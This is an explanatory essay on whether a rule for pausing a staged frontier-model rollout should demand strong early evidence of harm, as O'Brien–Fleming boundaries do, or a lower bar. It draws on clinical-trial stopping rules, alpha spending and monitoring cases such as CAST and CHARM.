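# Pausing a frontier model release on evidence of harm: should the bar for early evidence be high, as in O'Brien–Fleming boundaries, or low?

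## Interim looks and the O'Brien–Fleming rule

The O'Brien–Fleming boundary is a statistical rule for deciding whether to stop a clinical trial before its planned end. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published it in 1979, and it is now one of the most common ways of monitoring a trial. It allows a trial to stop very early only if the evidence is overwhelming. The required strength of evidence then falls as data accumulate, and by the end it is close to the ordinary standard for a single test.

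AI developers face a decision with some of the same structure. A developer may release a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its day) through a staged rollout, making it available to growing shares of users and deciding before each increase whether to go ahead. If evidence of harm comes in, the developer can pause, which here means reversibly halting the release or its expansion. A rule for pausing could follow the O'Brien–Fleming shape and require very strong evidence in the first days, then less later. It could also require the same strength of evidence throughout, or start with a low bar and raise it over time.

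No published work appears to apply O'Brien–Fleming boundaries to the release of frontier models. Arguments for any of these boundary shapes therefore have to draw on trial statistics, drug surveillance, decision theory and the record of actual pauses, and applying them to AI is an inference.

### Seventeen reports in the first days

Suppose a team receives a few reports of serious harm in the first days of a staged rollout and has to decide whether they are enough to pause it. The previous model drew such reports too, at a rate the team knows, so receiving some proves little.

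Suppose the team plans to look at the data five times, after equal amounts of use. If the new model is as safe as its predecessor, the team expects 10 new reports of serious harm at each look, or 50 in all. If the new model is twice as harmful, it expects 20 at each look, or 100 in all. At the first look, the team counts 17 reports.

Statisticians start from a null hypothesis, which here is that the new model is no more harmful than the old one. They then ask how far the data lie from what the null hypothesis predicts. The z-score measures this distance in standard deviations. For independent rare events the standard deviation of a count is roughly the square root of the expected count, so the z-score is (17 − 10)/√10, or about 2.2. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least this far from expectation. For a z-score of 2.2 it is about 0.027, counting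 surprises in both directions. By the usual convention a p-value below 0.05, which corresponds to a z-score beyond 1.96, counts as significant. (With counts this small the approximation is rough. The exact chance of 17 or more reports when 10 are expected is 0.027 in the upward direction alone, about twice what the approximation gives for that direction.)

The team can make two kinds of error. A false pause, or type I error, halts a model that is no more harmful than the accepted baseline. The probability of a false pause that a design allows is called α. Missed harm, or a type II error, is the failure to pause a model that is more harmful than the baseline. The power of the rule is the probability of pausing when there is a harm of a given size.

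### Why five looks need a special rule

If the team tested its data only once, a threshold of 0.05 would give a false-alarm rate of 5%. With five looks at the same threshold, the rate is higher, because an alarming count could occur by chance at any of them and trigger the pause.

*Lecture 4*, a set of University of Washington course slides on interim monitoring, tabulates how repeated looks at the 0.05 level raise the false-alarm rate. The rate is 8.3% with two equally spaced looks, 14.2% with five, 19.3% with ten and 24.8% with twenty. With unlimited looks, a false alarm is certain. Five tests on separate data would have a rate of 22.6%. Five looks at accumulating data have a lower rate because each look includes all the earlier data, so the results tend to agree. Half of the false alarms point towards harm, and the other half come from surprisingly low counts. With five looks, a team that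 pauses only on evidence of harm would therefore pause about 7% of harmless models, instead of the 2.5% it intended.

Klim McPherson, a British statistician, explained the problem to doctors in a two-page note in 1974. In *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, Gluud and Thorlund (2025) credit the note with bringing the problem to readers who could not follow the mathematics. McPherson's remedy was to make each test stricter. With ten looks, a threshold of 1.07% at each one keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

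In a clinical trial, an interim look is a planned check of the data before collection has ended. The stopping boundary is the strength of evidence required at each look to stop the trial. Many boundaries give the same overall false-alarm rate but differ in how much evidence they require at early looks compared with late ones.

### The boundary and its two rivals

The O'Brien–Fleming boundary follows from one simple idea, which is to put a fixed ceiling on a running total. Take each batch of data by itself and standardise it. In the rollout, this means subtracting 10 from the batch's count and dividing by √10. If the null hypothesis is true, each standardised batch behaves like an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Add up the first k batches and call the total S(k). Its variance is k, so the z-score for all the data up to look k is

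Z(k) = S(k)/√k.

Now let K be the total number of looks and stop as soon as S(k) reaches a constant ceiling, written C√K, in either direction. Dividing both sides by √k turns this into a condition on the z-score:

stop at look k if |Z(k)| ≥ C × √(K/k).

The constant C has no simple formula and has to be computed by numerical integration. It is the value for which a trial with no real effect has exactly the permitted chance of crossing the boundary at some look. For five looks and a two-sided false-positive rate of 5%, *Interim Analysis* (DeMets and Lan, 1994) gives C as 2.04. The boundary is then 2.04 × √5, or 4.56, at the first look and falls to 2.04 by the last.

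In 1977, the medical statistician Stuart Pocock proposed a simpler boundary that uses the same z-score threshold at every look, which is 2.41 for five looks. The Haybittle–Peto boundary, which originated in 1971, uses a p-value threshold of 0.001 at every interim look and the usual 0.05 at the end. The z-scores below come from *Discrete Sequential Boundaries for Clinical Trials* (Lan and DeMets, 1983), and the p-values come from the textbook chapter *Sequential methods and trial protocols*.

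| Look | O'Brien–Fleming z | O'Brien–Fleming p | Pocock z | Pocock p | Haybittle–Peto p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | 0.000005 | 2.41 | 0.0158 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 3.23 | 0.0013 | 2.41 | 0.0158 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 2.63 | 0.0085 | 2.41 | 0.0158 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 2.28 | 0.0228 | 2.41 | 0.0158 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 2.04 | 0.0417 | 2.41 | 0.0158 | 0.05 |

The p-values are two-sided and nominal, so each is the ordinary p-value at that look, uncorrected for the others. O'Brien–Fleming is a hard-early rule because it requires much stronger evidence at early looks than at late ones. Pocock's is a flat rule. An easy-early rule would accept a larger nominal p-value at early looks than at late ones, and none of the three boundaries does this. The 17 reports, with a z-score of 2.2, would trigger none of the three, but they would trigger a naive rule that pauses at 0.05.

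The Haybittle–Peto boundary can pause a release just after the evidence of harm has weakened, which helps to explain why O'Brien and Fleming chose the slope they did. Suppose that by the fourth look the rollout has produced 18 more reports than expected. The z-score is 2.8, short of the 3.3 that corresponds to 0.001, so the release continues. In the last batch only 7 reports arrive where 10 were expected. The surplus falls to 15 and the z-score to 2.1, but the threshold is now 1.96, so the rule pauses the model after its best week. The University of Washington slides describe the O'Brien–Fleming boundary as the steepest descent that avoids this kind of reversal. It sets a fixed ceiling on the surplus, so a surplus that has fallen since the last look cannot have newly crossed it.

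### Spending the false-alarm budget

These boundaries assume a fixed number of looks at equal intervals, but real monitoring is less regular. The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial randomly assigned 3,837 patients to propranolol or placebo, and its monitoring board used an O'Brien–Fleming boundary for seven planned meetings. The result came close to the boundary at the fifth meeting and crossed it at the sixth, with a z-score of 2.82 against a boundary of 2.23. The trial ended almost a year early. According to DeMets and Lan, critics then pointed out that the board had met by the calendar and not after equal numbers of deaths. It was also unclear what boundary would have applied if the board had decided to meet again a month later.

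These criticisms led Lan and DeMets to develop a more flexible method, which is now the standard one. It needs a clock that runs on evidence. The information fraction, written t, is the share of the planned total evidence collected so far, and it runs from 0 to 1. In a trial that counts deaths, t is the number of deaths so far divided by the number planned. In the rollout, a natural choice is the number of reports expected by now from a model as safe as the predecessor, divided by 50, which makes t equal to 0.2 at the first look. An alpha spending function then fixes how much of the permitted false-alarm probability the rule may use up by each value of t. It starts at 0 and ends at α. The two best-known functions imitate the two boundaries:

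O'Brien–Fleming type: α*(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z/√t)

Pocock type: α*(t) = α × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

Here Φ is the cumulative bell curve, and z is the value that a standard bell curve exceeds with probability α/2. For a rule that tests only for harm, with α at 0.025, z is 2.24. Among 1,000 releases of models exactly as safe as their predecessors, both functions allow 25 false pauses but distribute them very differently over time.

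| Information fraction | False pauses so far, O'Brien–Fleming type | False pauses so far, Pocock type |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | fewer than 0.001 | 7.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 13.1 |
| 0.6 | 3.8 | 17.7 |
| 0.8 | 12.2 | 21.6 |
| 1.0 | 25 | 25 |

In the O'Brien–Fleming column, each step is larger than the one before, so the curve is convex and the rule spends its budget late. The Pocock steps shrink instead, giving a concave curve and early spending. By the second look, the Pocock-type rule has spent half its budget, while the O'Brien–Fleming rule has spent less than a fiftieth.

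The boundary is calculated one look at a time, in order. The University of Washington slides give the example of a trial planned to end after 200 deaths, whose board first meets after 58. The information fraction is then 0.29, the O'Brien–Fleming-type function allows a false-alarm probability of about 0.00003 by that point, and the corresponding z-score boundary is 4.00. The boundary falls to 2.81 at a second meeting after 110 deaths and to 1.97 at the end. The calculation requires knowing the planned total of 200 deaths in advance, but not when the board will meet. A model that stays on the market has no obvious equivalent of that total.

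A team can raise the false-alarm rate slightly by looking more often once the results begin to worry it. DeMets and Lan report that even more than doubling the frequency of looks in response to a strong trend has very little effect on the rate under either of these functions. Deliberate abuse of a spending function can double the rate in the worst case, though the commonly used functions are fairly robust even to that.

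Lan and DeMets call the O'Brien–Fleming curve "very conservative at the beginning", especially with many looks, and suggest capping the z-score boundary at a constant such as 3.5. In a one-sided example at 5%, the cap lowers the first boundary from 4.23 to 3.50, raises the second from 2.89 to 2.91, and leaves the last three unchanged. The very high first boundary therefore adds almost nothing to error control, because so little of the allowed error is assigned to that look. In a model release rule that copies the O'Brien–Fleming shape, the first boundary is the easiest part to relax.

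*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses alpha spending to decide whether an AI agent may adopt changes it has proposed to itself. It divides alpha across a series of different updates, giving later ones less, so the shape of its schedule has no direct bearing on repeated looks at a single release. The paper also explains that the schedule limits false acceptances but doesn't guarantee that good updates get through. Similarly, a spending function for pauses limits false pauses, but how often the rule misses a harmful model must be calculated separately and depends on how harmful the model is.

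### Hard early on which scale?

Calling the O'Brien–Fleming boundary "hard early" is natural if one thinks in p-values. On other scales it looks different.

The O'Brien–Fleming rule sets the same boundary for the running total of excess reports at every look. In the rollout, that boundary is about 14 reports more than expected. The equivalent boundary for the z-score falls from 4.56 at the first look to 2.04 at the fifth, in inverse proportion to the square root of the information collected. The boundary for the estimated effect falls faster, in inverse proportion to the information itself, because the estimate is the running total divided by the information. To trigger the rule, the new model's report rate must appear to be 2.4 times its predecessor's at the first look, but only 1.3 times at the fifth.

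Pocock's boundary is flat in z-scores, but in surplus reports it rises from about 8 at the first look to 17 at the last. To someone who watches only the raw surplus, the O'Brien–Fleming boundary would seem equally strict at every look, and Pocock's would seem lenient at the start.

A release team that has never heard of these boundaries may still write down a rule of thumb, which will determine how the bar changes from look to look. "Pause if we see 15 more reports than expected" is roughly an O'Brien–Fleming rule. "Pause if the report rate doubles" is the opposite. A doubled rate means a surplus of 10 reports at the first look (a z-score of 3.2) and 50 at the fifth (a z-score of 7.1), so the rule is easy-early in p-values. By the fifth look, it can fail to trigger a pause even on evidence that any statistician would call conclusive. To keep the comparison fair, the terms hard-early, flat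 and easy-early always refer here to the nominal p-value.

### Why trials want this shape for benefit

Three features of trials explain why boundaries that demand strong early evidence became popular, though this took time. By Gluud and Thorlund's account, statisticians argued through the 1980s and 1990s about the best way to spend alpha, and most came to favour conservative boundaries only in the late 1990s or early 2000s. Pocock himself eventually recommended against using the Pocock boundary.

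The least controversial feature of the O'Brien–Fleming rule is how little it adds to the size of a trial. O'Brien and Fleming (1979), in *A Multiple Testing Procedure for Clinical Trials*, showed that their procedure has virtually the same error rate and power as a single test at the end. The final threshold of 2.04 is close to the 1.96 used for a single test, so a trial that runs its full course loses almost no power. In one example from the University of Washington slides, a trial without interim looks needs 165 patients per group. With four looks, it needs 168 under an O'Brien–Fleming-type boundary and 195 under a Pocock-type boundary. Under Pocock's boundary, a trial that finishes with a p-value of 0.03 counts as a failure, which many clinicians find hard to accept.

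Stata's *Introduction to group sequential designs*, a software manual, notes that conservative boundaries offer little chance of stopping early unless the true effect is quite large, so the average trial is not much shorter than one with no interim looks. *A General Framework for Optimal Group Sequential Testing via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2026) reports optimised tests with expected sample sizes 24% to 33% smaller than O'Brien–Fleming's. A trial sponsor who fears an inconclusive final result may gladly accept the larger expected sample. It is less clear whether a release team should, since each additional observation is a user exposed to the model.

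Early data are also noisy and unrepresentative. DeMets and Lan explain that the heart attack trial used O'Brien–Fleming partly because the first patients in a trial may differ from later ones, there are few early events, and randomisation may not yet have balanced the groups. The first users of a new model presumably differ from later ones too, though that is a guess by analogy.

Noise also exaggerates the estimates from trials that stop early, because a trial stops when its estimate is high, and estimates are high partly through luck. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* simulates trials of a treatment with a true effect of 0.35, using Pocock's boundary and ten looks. The trials that reached significance averaged an effect of 0.53, and the rest averaged 0.23. A stricter early boundary makes early stops rarer but their estimates more exaggerated. If the model in the rollout is actually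 twice as harmful as its predecessor, any O'Brien–Fleming pause at the first look will come with an estimate that it is at least 2.4 times as harmful.

*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) measured this exaggeration by comparing 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials on the same 63 questions that had not stopped early. It compared their relative risks, meaning the risk of a bad outcome with treatment divided by the risk without it. On average, the relative risk in the trials that stopped early was 0.71 times that in the completed trials (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.77). If the completed trials showed a 20% reduction in risk, one would expect those that stopped early to show a reduction of about 43%. If the completed trials showed no benefit, those that stopped early would still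 show a 29% reduction. For 39 of the 63 questions, the completed trials taken together found no significant benefit. The gap was largest where the trial that stopped early had recorded fewer than 500 events. After adjustment for the number of events, having a formal stopping rule made no significant difference to the gap.

Several leading trial statisticians objected. Berry, Carlin and Connor (2010), in *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit*, argued that the comparison sorts trials by their own results, which is like moving patients who did well into the treatment group afterwards and then concluding that the treatment works. Goodman, Berry and Wittes added that estimates from trials with early stopping have negligible bias on average, and that pooling all the trials on a question removes the exaggeration. Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming accepted that there is a modest upward bias in the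 trials that stop, but said established methods can correct for it. Guyatt, Bassler and Montori replied that hardly anyone uses those methods, and that the truncated trials still looked too good when compared with a pool that included them, with a ratio of 0.85.

The critics are right about where the gap comes from, but a reader of a trial that stopped early sees only the result that crossed the line, not an average over all trials. For that result the exaggeration is real, whether the better figure is 0.71 or 0.85. A release team that has just paused is in the same position, and it has far fewer than 500 events. In the example it expects 50 events from a safe model over the whole rollout, so it should not trust its first estimate of how harmful the model is. The pause may still have been right, because the harm can be real even when the estimate is badly inflated, and a decision to pause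 needs less precision than a published claim about how well a drug works.

The last feature is that stopping for benefit ends the experiment. Patients in the control group move to the new treatment, so the trial loses its only clean comparison. The heart attack trial showed that propranolol worked for about three years, but because it stopped early, it could not show whether the drug worked for five. Doctors elsewhere may also change what they prescribe. For this reason Pocock (2005), in *When (Not) to Stop a Clinical Trial for Benefit*, asks for "proof beyond reasonable doubt" that the difference is enough to affect future practice. By that standard even O'Brien–Fleming is too lenient near the end, since its last interim look accepts a p-value of about 0.02. Pocock prefers the Haybittle–Peto threshold of 0.001, and would not apply even that while there are still few events.

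An earlier review, *Randomized Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* (Montori, Devereaux and colleagues, 2005), supports this caution. It found that such trials report implausibly large effects, particularly when events are few. Its median trial stopped with 66 events. Pocock points out that a p-value of 0.001 with 66 events requires a split of at least 46 to 20, or a 57% reduction in risk, which few treatments in medicine achieve.

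Pocock's best example is CHARM, a programme that tested the drug candesartan in 7,599 patients with heart failure. At the fourth interim look there had been 260 deaths on the drug and 339 on placebo, a 24% reduction in risk that crossed the 0.001 boundary. The monitoring committee voted to continue. By the planned end there had been 886 deaths on the drug and 945 on placebo, a 9% reduction with a p-value of 0.055. If the committee had stopped the trial early, doctors would have believed the benefit was more than twice as large as the full data support. But Pocock thinks it was right to halt a comparison of atorvastatin and placebo in 10,305 patients with high blood pressure, after 100 major coronary events on the drug and 154 on placebo, partly because other trials of similar drugs pointed the same way.

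### Early against late, benefit against harm

All of this concerns stopping for benefit. Pocock comments only briefly on harm: "Stopping for harm or futility is another matter". The term "asymmetric" can cause confusion here because people apply it to boundaries for two unrelated reasons.

The two-sided O'Brien–Fleming boundary sets a higher bar for early evidence than for late evidence, but it sets the same bar for benefit and harm. At its first look, a trial needs a z-score of 4.56 to stop because the drug is saving lives, and the same 4.56 in the other direction to stop because the drug is killing people. Lan and DeMets call for "asymmetric boundaries", which would treat benefit and harm differently. They reason that nobody runs a trial to prove that a new drug is dangerous, so patients should be protected by a separate harm bound, which applies only to evidence of harm.

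A separate harm bound can have any shape over time. It can be lower than the benefit bound at every look and still be much higher in the first week than in the last, or it can stay constant. So a release team with 17 reports at the first look cannot decide whether to pause just from knowing that medicine often treats harm more cautiously than benefit. A team would not pause a model for causing less harm than expected, so it has only one bound to set. It has to decide how high that bound should be and whether it should be higher at the start.

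## How clinical trials set the bar for harm

Trial statisticians separated the bounds for benefit and harm soon after the O'Brien–Fleming rule appeared. DeMets and Ware (1982), in *Asymmetric Group Sequential Boundaries for Monitoring Clinical-Trials*, designed a rule for trials that compare a treatment with a placebo. Under this rule, a trial can stop early for benefit only if the evidence meets the O'Brien–Fleming standard. It can stop early on weaker evidence if the treatment looks ineffective or harmful, as in their 1980 procedure.

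In their collection of case studies, *Data Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, DeMets, Furberg and Friedman (2006) give the same reason for the difference as Lan and DeMets: investigators generally have no interest in proving harm to the usual standard. The Coronary Drug Project, which tested lipid-lowering drugs in heart attack survivors, shows how little evidence can be enough. In 1973 its committees dropped low-dose oestrogen when 19.9% of the patients on it had died, against 18.8% on placebo, a gap that chance easily explains. Patients on oestrogen also had more blood clots. Oestrogen could finish significantly ahead only if no more than 1.5% of the surviving patients on it died in the rest of the trial, against 6.4% on placebo. The committees did not need proof of harm because a benefit was no longer realistic.

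The slope of this lower boundary can decide whether a trial continues. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* applies different rules to data from a completed trial in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. By the second look, the hazard ratio (the rate of bad outcomes with the treatment divided by the rate without it) was about 0.87, a smaller advantage than the investigators had hoped for. A Pocock-type boundary would have stopped the trial there as unlikely to succeed, while an O'Brien–Fleming-type boundary would have let it continue. Using Pocock-type boundaries in both directions also raised the required number of patients from 702 to 838. DeMets and Ware's design avoids part of that increase because it keeps the O'Brien–Fleming rule for benefit.

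### Two bounds in one trial

gsDesign's software guide *Futility and harm bounds for overall survival monitoring* applies a current version of the idea to an example cancer trial with five yearly looks and 657 expected deaths. The benefit bound is of the O'Brien–Fleming type and allows a 1.25% chance of a false claim of benefit. The harm bound is of the Pocock type and allows a 10% chance of a false alarm. A futility bound lies between them, for treatments that are merely unlikely to succeed. In the table, the z-scores for harm measure how strongly the results count against the treatment.

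| Look | Information so far | z needed for benefit | z needed for harm | Hazard ratio at the harm bound | False harm alarms so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 7.43 | 2.11 | 1.64 | 1.7% |
| 2 | 38% | 3.86 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 5.1% |
| 3 | 63% | 2.93 | 1.73 | 1.18 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 83% | 2.53 | 1.72 | 1.16 | 8.9% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.31 | 1.71 | 1.14 | 10.0% |

At the first look, stopping for benefit is practically impossible, but an observed death rate 64% higher on the treatment is enough to stop for harm. The guide describes Pocock-type spending as preferable for harm because early detection protects patients. The one-sided p-value needed to stop for harm starts at 0.017 and levels off at about 0.043, so the bound is slightly stricter at first and then almost flat.

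Whether early reports trigger a pause depends on both the total false-alarm allowance and how early it is spent. If a release team used this harm bound for the rollout with 17 early reports, the threshold at the first look would be a z-score of about 1.9, and the reports, at 2.2, would trigger a pause. They would not trigger one if the team kept the 10% allowance but spent it in the O'Brien–Fleming way, because the threshold would be 3.5. They would also fall short with Pocock-type spending and an allowance of only 2.5%, which would put the threshold at 2.4.

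The guide recommends making the harm and futility bounds non-binding. A binding bound assumes that the trial will stop when the results cross it. This slightly lowers the final benefit threshold, from 2.31 to 2.25, because a stopped trial can't produce a false claim of benefit. But if the people in charge continue the trial anyway, the chance of a false claim rises above the planned level. With a non-binding bound, the benefit threshold doesn't depend on the trial stopping, so they can overrule the bound without invalidating the rest of the design. According to gsDesign, regulators generally expect non-binding bounds. gsDesign also describes draft guidance from 2024 in which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks sponsors of certain cancer trials to set boundaries for harm in advance.

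CHARM, the candesartan programme that continued after crossing its boundary for benefit, had a steeper harm bound. For benefit, it required a p-value below 0.0001 in the first 18 months and below 0.001 afterwards. For harm, the thresholds were 0.001 and 0.01. CHARM accepted weaker evidence of harm than of benefit throughout, but required stronger evidence of harm in the first 18 months than later.

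MOXCON, a trial of moxonidine for heart failure, had a similarly steep bound for benefit, but its threshold for harm was a one-sided p-value of 0.05. Its monitoring committee recommended stopping after 71 of an expected 724 deaths, 46 on the drug and 25 on placebo. That split has a z-score of about 2.5, which would not have met CHARM's early threshold for harm.

### Stopping on a handful of cases

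Small trials of toxic treatments can be paused on even weaker evidence. *A safety study of intraoperative radiation therapy following stereotactic body radiation therapy* is the protocol of a pancreatic cancer trial in which about 25% of patients are expected to have serious complications. The trial suspends enrolment if two of the first three patients have one. If the true rate is 25%, that would happen 16% of the time, so the rule amounts to pausing at a p-value of 0.16. The trial also suspends enrolment after six patients, whatever their results, to allow time to follow them up.

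*PIONEER-Panc*, the protocol of another pancreatic cancer trial, describes a similar rule that can be applied to an experimental treatment, with patients treated in groups of ten. It sets a ceiling of 30% for serious side effects and stops the treatment if 5 of the first 10 patients have them, or 8 of the first 20, or 12 of the first 30. If the true rate is exactly 30%, these counts have p-values of 0.15, 0.23 and 0.16, so the rule requires very little evidence, and roughly the same amount at each check. By direct calculation, it would stop a treatment exactly at the ceiling about 30% of the time, and one with a true rate of 20% about 5% of the time. A rule this sensitive is tolerable if most acceptable treatments are well below the ceiling.

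Crossing such a bound can in effect pause a trial instead of ending it. *Phase 2 trial of palbociclib and ganitumab* tested a drug combination for a bone cancer. Its original rule required stopping if two of nine patients had serious side effects. After the results triggered that rule, the investigators amended the protocol and adopted a new stopping rule.

### Counting the patients harmed

A harm bound exists to reduce the number of people hurt, so one can judge it by that number directly. Martens and Logan (2024), in *Statistical rules for safety monitoring in clinical trials*, compared several rules on the toxicities (serious side effects) that patients can expect to suffer under each, and on power. They included Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming tests along with two other families:

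- A sequential probability ratio test compares how probable the data are under an excessive toxicity rate and under the tolerable rate. It stops the trial when the ratio passes a fixed value.
- A Bayesian beta-binomial rule starts from a prior estimate of the toxicity rate, which carries the weight of a chosen number of imaginary patients. It stops when the rate is probably too high. If the prior is weak, a few real cases can outweigh it.

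Martens and Logan found that rules with a low early bar generally led to fewer toxicities but had less power, because they had to be more permissive later. They recommended Pocock or weak-prior Bayesian rules, reasoning that the goal is to minimise the number of patients an unsafe treatment harms.

Their later paper, *TITE-Safety* (Martens, Lian and Logan, 2025), complicates that advice. It developed rules that count a patient who is partway through follow-up as a fraction of a patient. When the treatment was too toxic, most of these rules led to fewer toxicities than versions that waited for complete follow-up, by 5–8% with a 30-day follow-up and 15–22% with a 100-day one. In simulations of six rules with groups of 50 and 200 patients, O'Brien–Fleming again had the most power and Pocock the least, but this time both led to more toxicities than the other rules.

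Martens and colleagues attribute Pocock's poor result to using too much of its allowed 5% false-alarm rate early. It used at least half on the first tenth of the patients, which left little for the rest of the trial. The weak-prior Bayesian rule had a milder form of the same problem. A probability ratio test aimed at a large excess of harm led to the fewest toxicities, followed by a Bayesian rule with a strong prior.

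They also redesigned the monitoring of a real trial of bone marrow transplants for 30 children with sickle cell disease. The monitoring tracked severe graft-versus-host disease, for which the tolerable rate was 15%. The table shows how three rules would perform if the true rate were 35%.

| Rule | False alarms at 15% | Chance of stopping at 35% | Expected toxicities | Expected patients enrolled | Expected days |
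|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien–Fleming | 4.8% | 81.7% | 6.9 | 20.6 | 998 |
| Bayesian, strong prior | 5.1% | 79.3% | 6.4 | 18.9 | 922 |
| Probability ratio test | 4.7% | 74.7% | 6.0 | 17.8 | 881 |

The differences are modest. Replacing O'Brien–Fleming with the probability ratio test spares about one child from the complication, but raises the chance of missing the harm from 18% to 25%. Martens and colleagues favour the Bayesian rule as a compromise. It stops the trial at four cases in six patients, for example, or eight in 25. If the true rate is 15%, those counts have p-values of about 0.006 and 0.026. The rule therefore still requires stronger evidence early in the trial, but its threshold loosens far less than that of O'Brien–Fleming, whose p-value thresholds over five looks differ by a factor of several thousand.

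A team can also choose a boundary between O'Brien–Fleming's and Pocock's. *Create and Evaluate Stopping Rules for Safety Monitoring*, a software manual by Martens and Lian, includes a family of tests with one adjustable number, Δ, which gives the O'Brien–Fleming boundary at 0 and Pocock's at 0.5. By the same formula, a value above 0.5 would give a rule with a lower bar for early evidence than for later evidence. The studies described here don't report on one, but Pocock's poor performance under frequent checking suggests that such a rule would do even worse.

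### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The best-known case of early harm comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). In the 1980s many doctors gave the drugs encainide and flecainide to heart attack survivors with irregular heartbeats. The irregular beats predicted sudden death and the drugs suppressed them, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives. CAST tested these two drugs and a third, moricizine, against placebo. According to the University of Washington slides, the investigators were so confident that they proposed testing only for benefit, at a one-sided level of 5%. The monitoring committee tightened this to 2.5% and added a symmetric boundary for harm.

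That boundary was much less steep than O'Brien–Fleming. It used half of its 2.5% error allowance evenly as data arrived and kept the rest for the final analysis. In September 1988 the committee saw the first results, with 3 sudden deaths or cardiac arrests among 576 patients in one group and 19 among 571 in the other. These results represented about 5% of the expected information. The z-score was 3.43, which would have crossed the boundary of 3.22 had it already been in force. The committee had chosen not to know which group was taking the drugs, and it decided to continue the trial whichever group it was.

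By April 1989 there were 48 events, 35 of them in the group taking the drugs. The z-score was 3.22, against a boundary of 2.97. The committee recommended stopping encainide and flecainide, which accounted for most of the harm. In the final count, 63 of the 755 patients on those two drugs had died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

An O'Brien–Fleming-type harm bound would have let the trial continue. With the same overall false-alarm rate, its threshold in April 1989 would have been about 5.5, which 48 events could have reached only with a split of roughly 43 to 5. If later events had divided between the groups as the first 48 did, the results would have crossed the bound after about 80 events, with about 25 of the additional 30 or so in patients taking the drugs.

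The committee allowed moricizine to continue in a second trial, this time with a higher false-alarm allowance for harm (5%) than for benefit (2.5%). It also asked for a placebo group in the two-week introductory phase, which had not had one in the first trial. By July 1991, 15 patients on moricizine and 3 on placebo had died suddenly during that phase, and the committee ended the trial.

CAST is a strong argument against a very steep harm bound, but it does not support acting on every early crossing. The September 1988 count of 19 events to 3 was incomplete. DeMets and colleagues report that including all the events that had occurred by then would have made it 22 to 10, and that this count would not have crossed the boundary. A committee that stopped the trial on the first count would have been right that the drugs were harmful, but its evidence would have weakened once the missing events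 were added.

### Why a committee may want firm evidence

Not every trial sets a lower bar for harm than for benefit. The casebook edited by DeMets and colleagues includes nine trials with signs of harm, and eight of those trials ended early. The editors say that committees typically act on weaker evidence of harm, but most of these trials used symmetric boundaries, which set the same bar for harm as for benefit. The exceptions were MOXCON and the moricizine part of CAST.

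A committee may want strong evidence because it has to convince doctors outside the trial. Encainide and flecainide were already in wide use when CAST began. If the committee had stopped the trial on evidence that doctors found unconvincing, those doctors might have kept prescribing the drugs, and the patients in the trial would have taken the risk for nothing. But the Declaration of Helsinki, the main international code of research ethics, puts the well-being of trial participants above the interests of science and society. DeMets and colleagues leave it to the committee to balance these concerns, and don't offer a formula.

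Early signs of harm can also reverse. In HERS, a trial of hormone therapy in women after menopause, the hormone group had more deaths from coronary heart disease early on, with a nominal p-value of 0.02. The monitoring committee let the trial continue, and by the end the relative risk for the main outcome, which combined these deaths with non-fatal heart attacks, was 0.99. In a trial of tight blood-sugar control for type 1 diabetes, an early marker of eye damage at first got worse in some of the tightly controlled patients. The trend later reversed, and the trial ended early because the benefit was so clear. Stopping at the first sign of harm would have denied diabetic patients a very effective treatment.

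Sometimes the early signal comes from faulty data. The Nocturnal Oxygen Therapy Trial compared 12 and 24 hours of oxygen a day for people with chronic lung disease. Among the sickest patients, 12 died with the shorter treatment and 5 with the longer, a nominal p-value of 0.01. The committee considered stopping the trial for this subgroup but first asked every clinic for up-to-date figures. Two clinics had been slow to report deaths, and the difference disappeared when their data were included.

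Committees look at many outcomes and subgroups, and some will look alarming by chance. In the Coronary Drug Project, the committee searched 48 patient characteristics to find out who was dying more often on the drug dextrothyroxine. It found one subgroup in which the drug seemed harmful and another in which it seemed protective. Because a search that wide could have turned up both findings by chance, the committee waited several more months. In the new data, the apparent harm persisted, with 5.4% of patients dying on the drug and 3.8% on placebo. The apparent protection disappeared, with 2.5% dying on the drug and 2.4% on placebo. The committee then voted unanimously to stop the drug in the first subgroup and seven to six to stop it in the second.

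A treatment can also raise one risk while lowering another. The Women's Health Initiative, which ran large trials of oestrogen, combined seven conditions into a global index of harm and benefit. The Breast Cancer Prevention Trial used eleven conditions, and one version of its index weighted each by how long patients with it could expect to live. Both trials treated the index as supporting evidence, not as the main outcome. A release team that sets a separate bound for each kind of harm faces the same problem, since a new model could produce more reports of one harm and fewer of another.

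### Boundaries advise, committees judge

In most large trials, a boundary is advice to a monitoring committee, a small group of experts who see the results while almost everyone else remains blinded. The members should be independent of the investigators and the sponsor, since they may have to recommend something that neither wants. The sponsor usually makes the final decision. According to the University of Washington slides, sponsors almost always accept the committee's recommendation.

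In RESOLVD, a pilot study of heart failure treatments, the monitoring committee voted unanimously to stop because of safety concerns, but the study's leaders disagreed. The trial had no written charter or stopping boundaries agreed in advance. An outside panel found no clear evidence of harm but advised against lightly overturning a unanimous vote. In ALLHAT, a trial of blood pressure drugs, the committee voted narrowly to continue with doxazosin. Because the vote was close, the sponsor convened a second group, which unanimously recommended dropping the drug.

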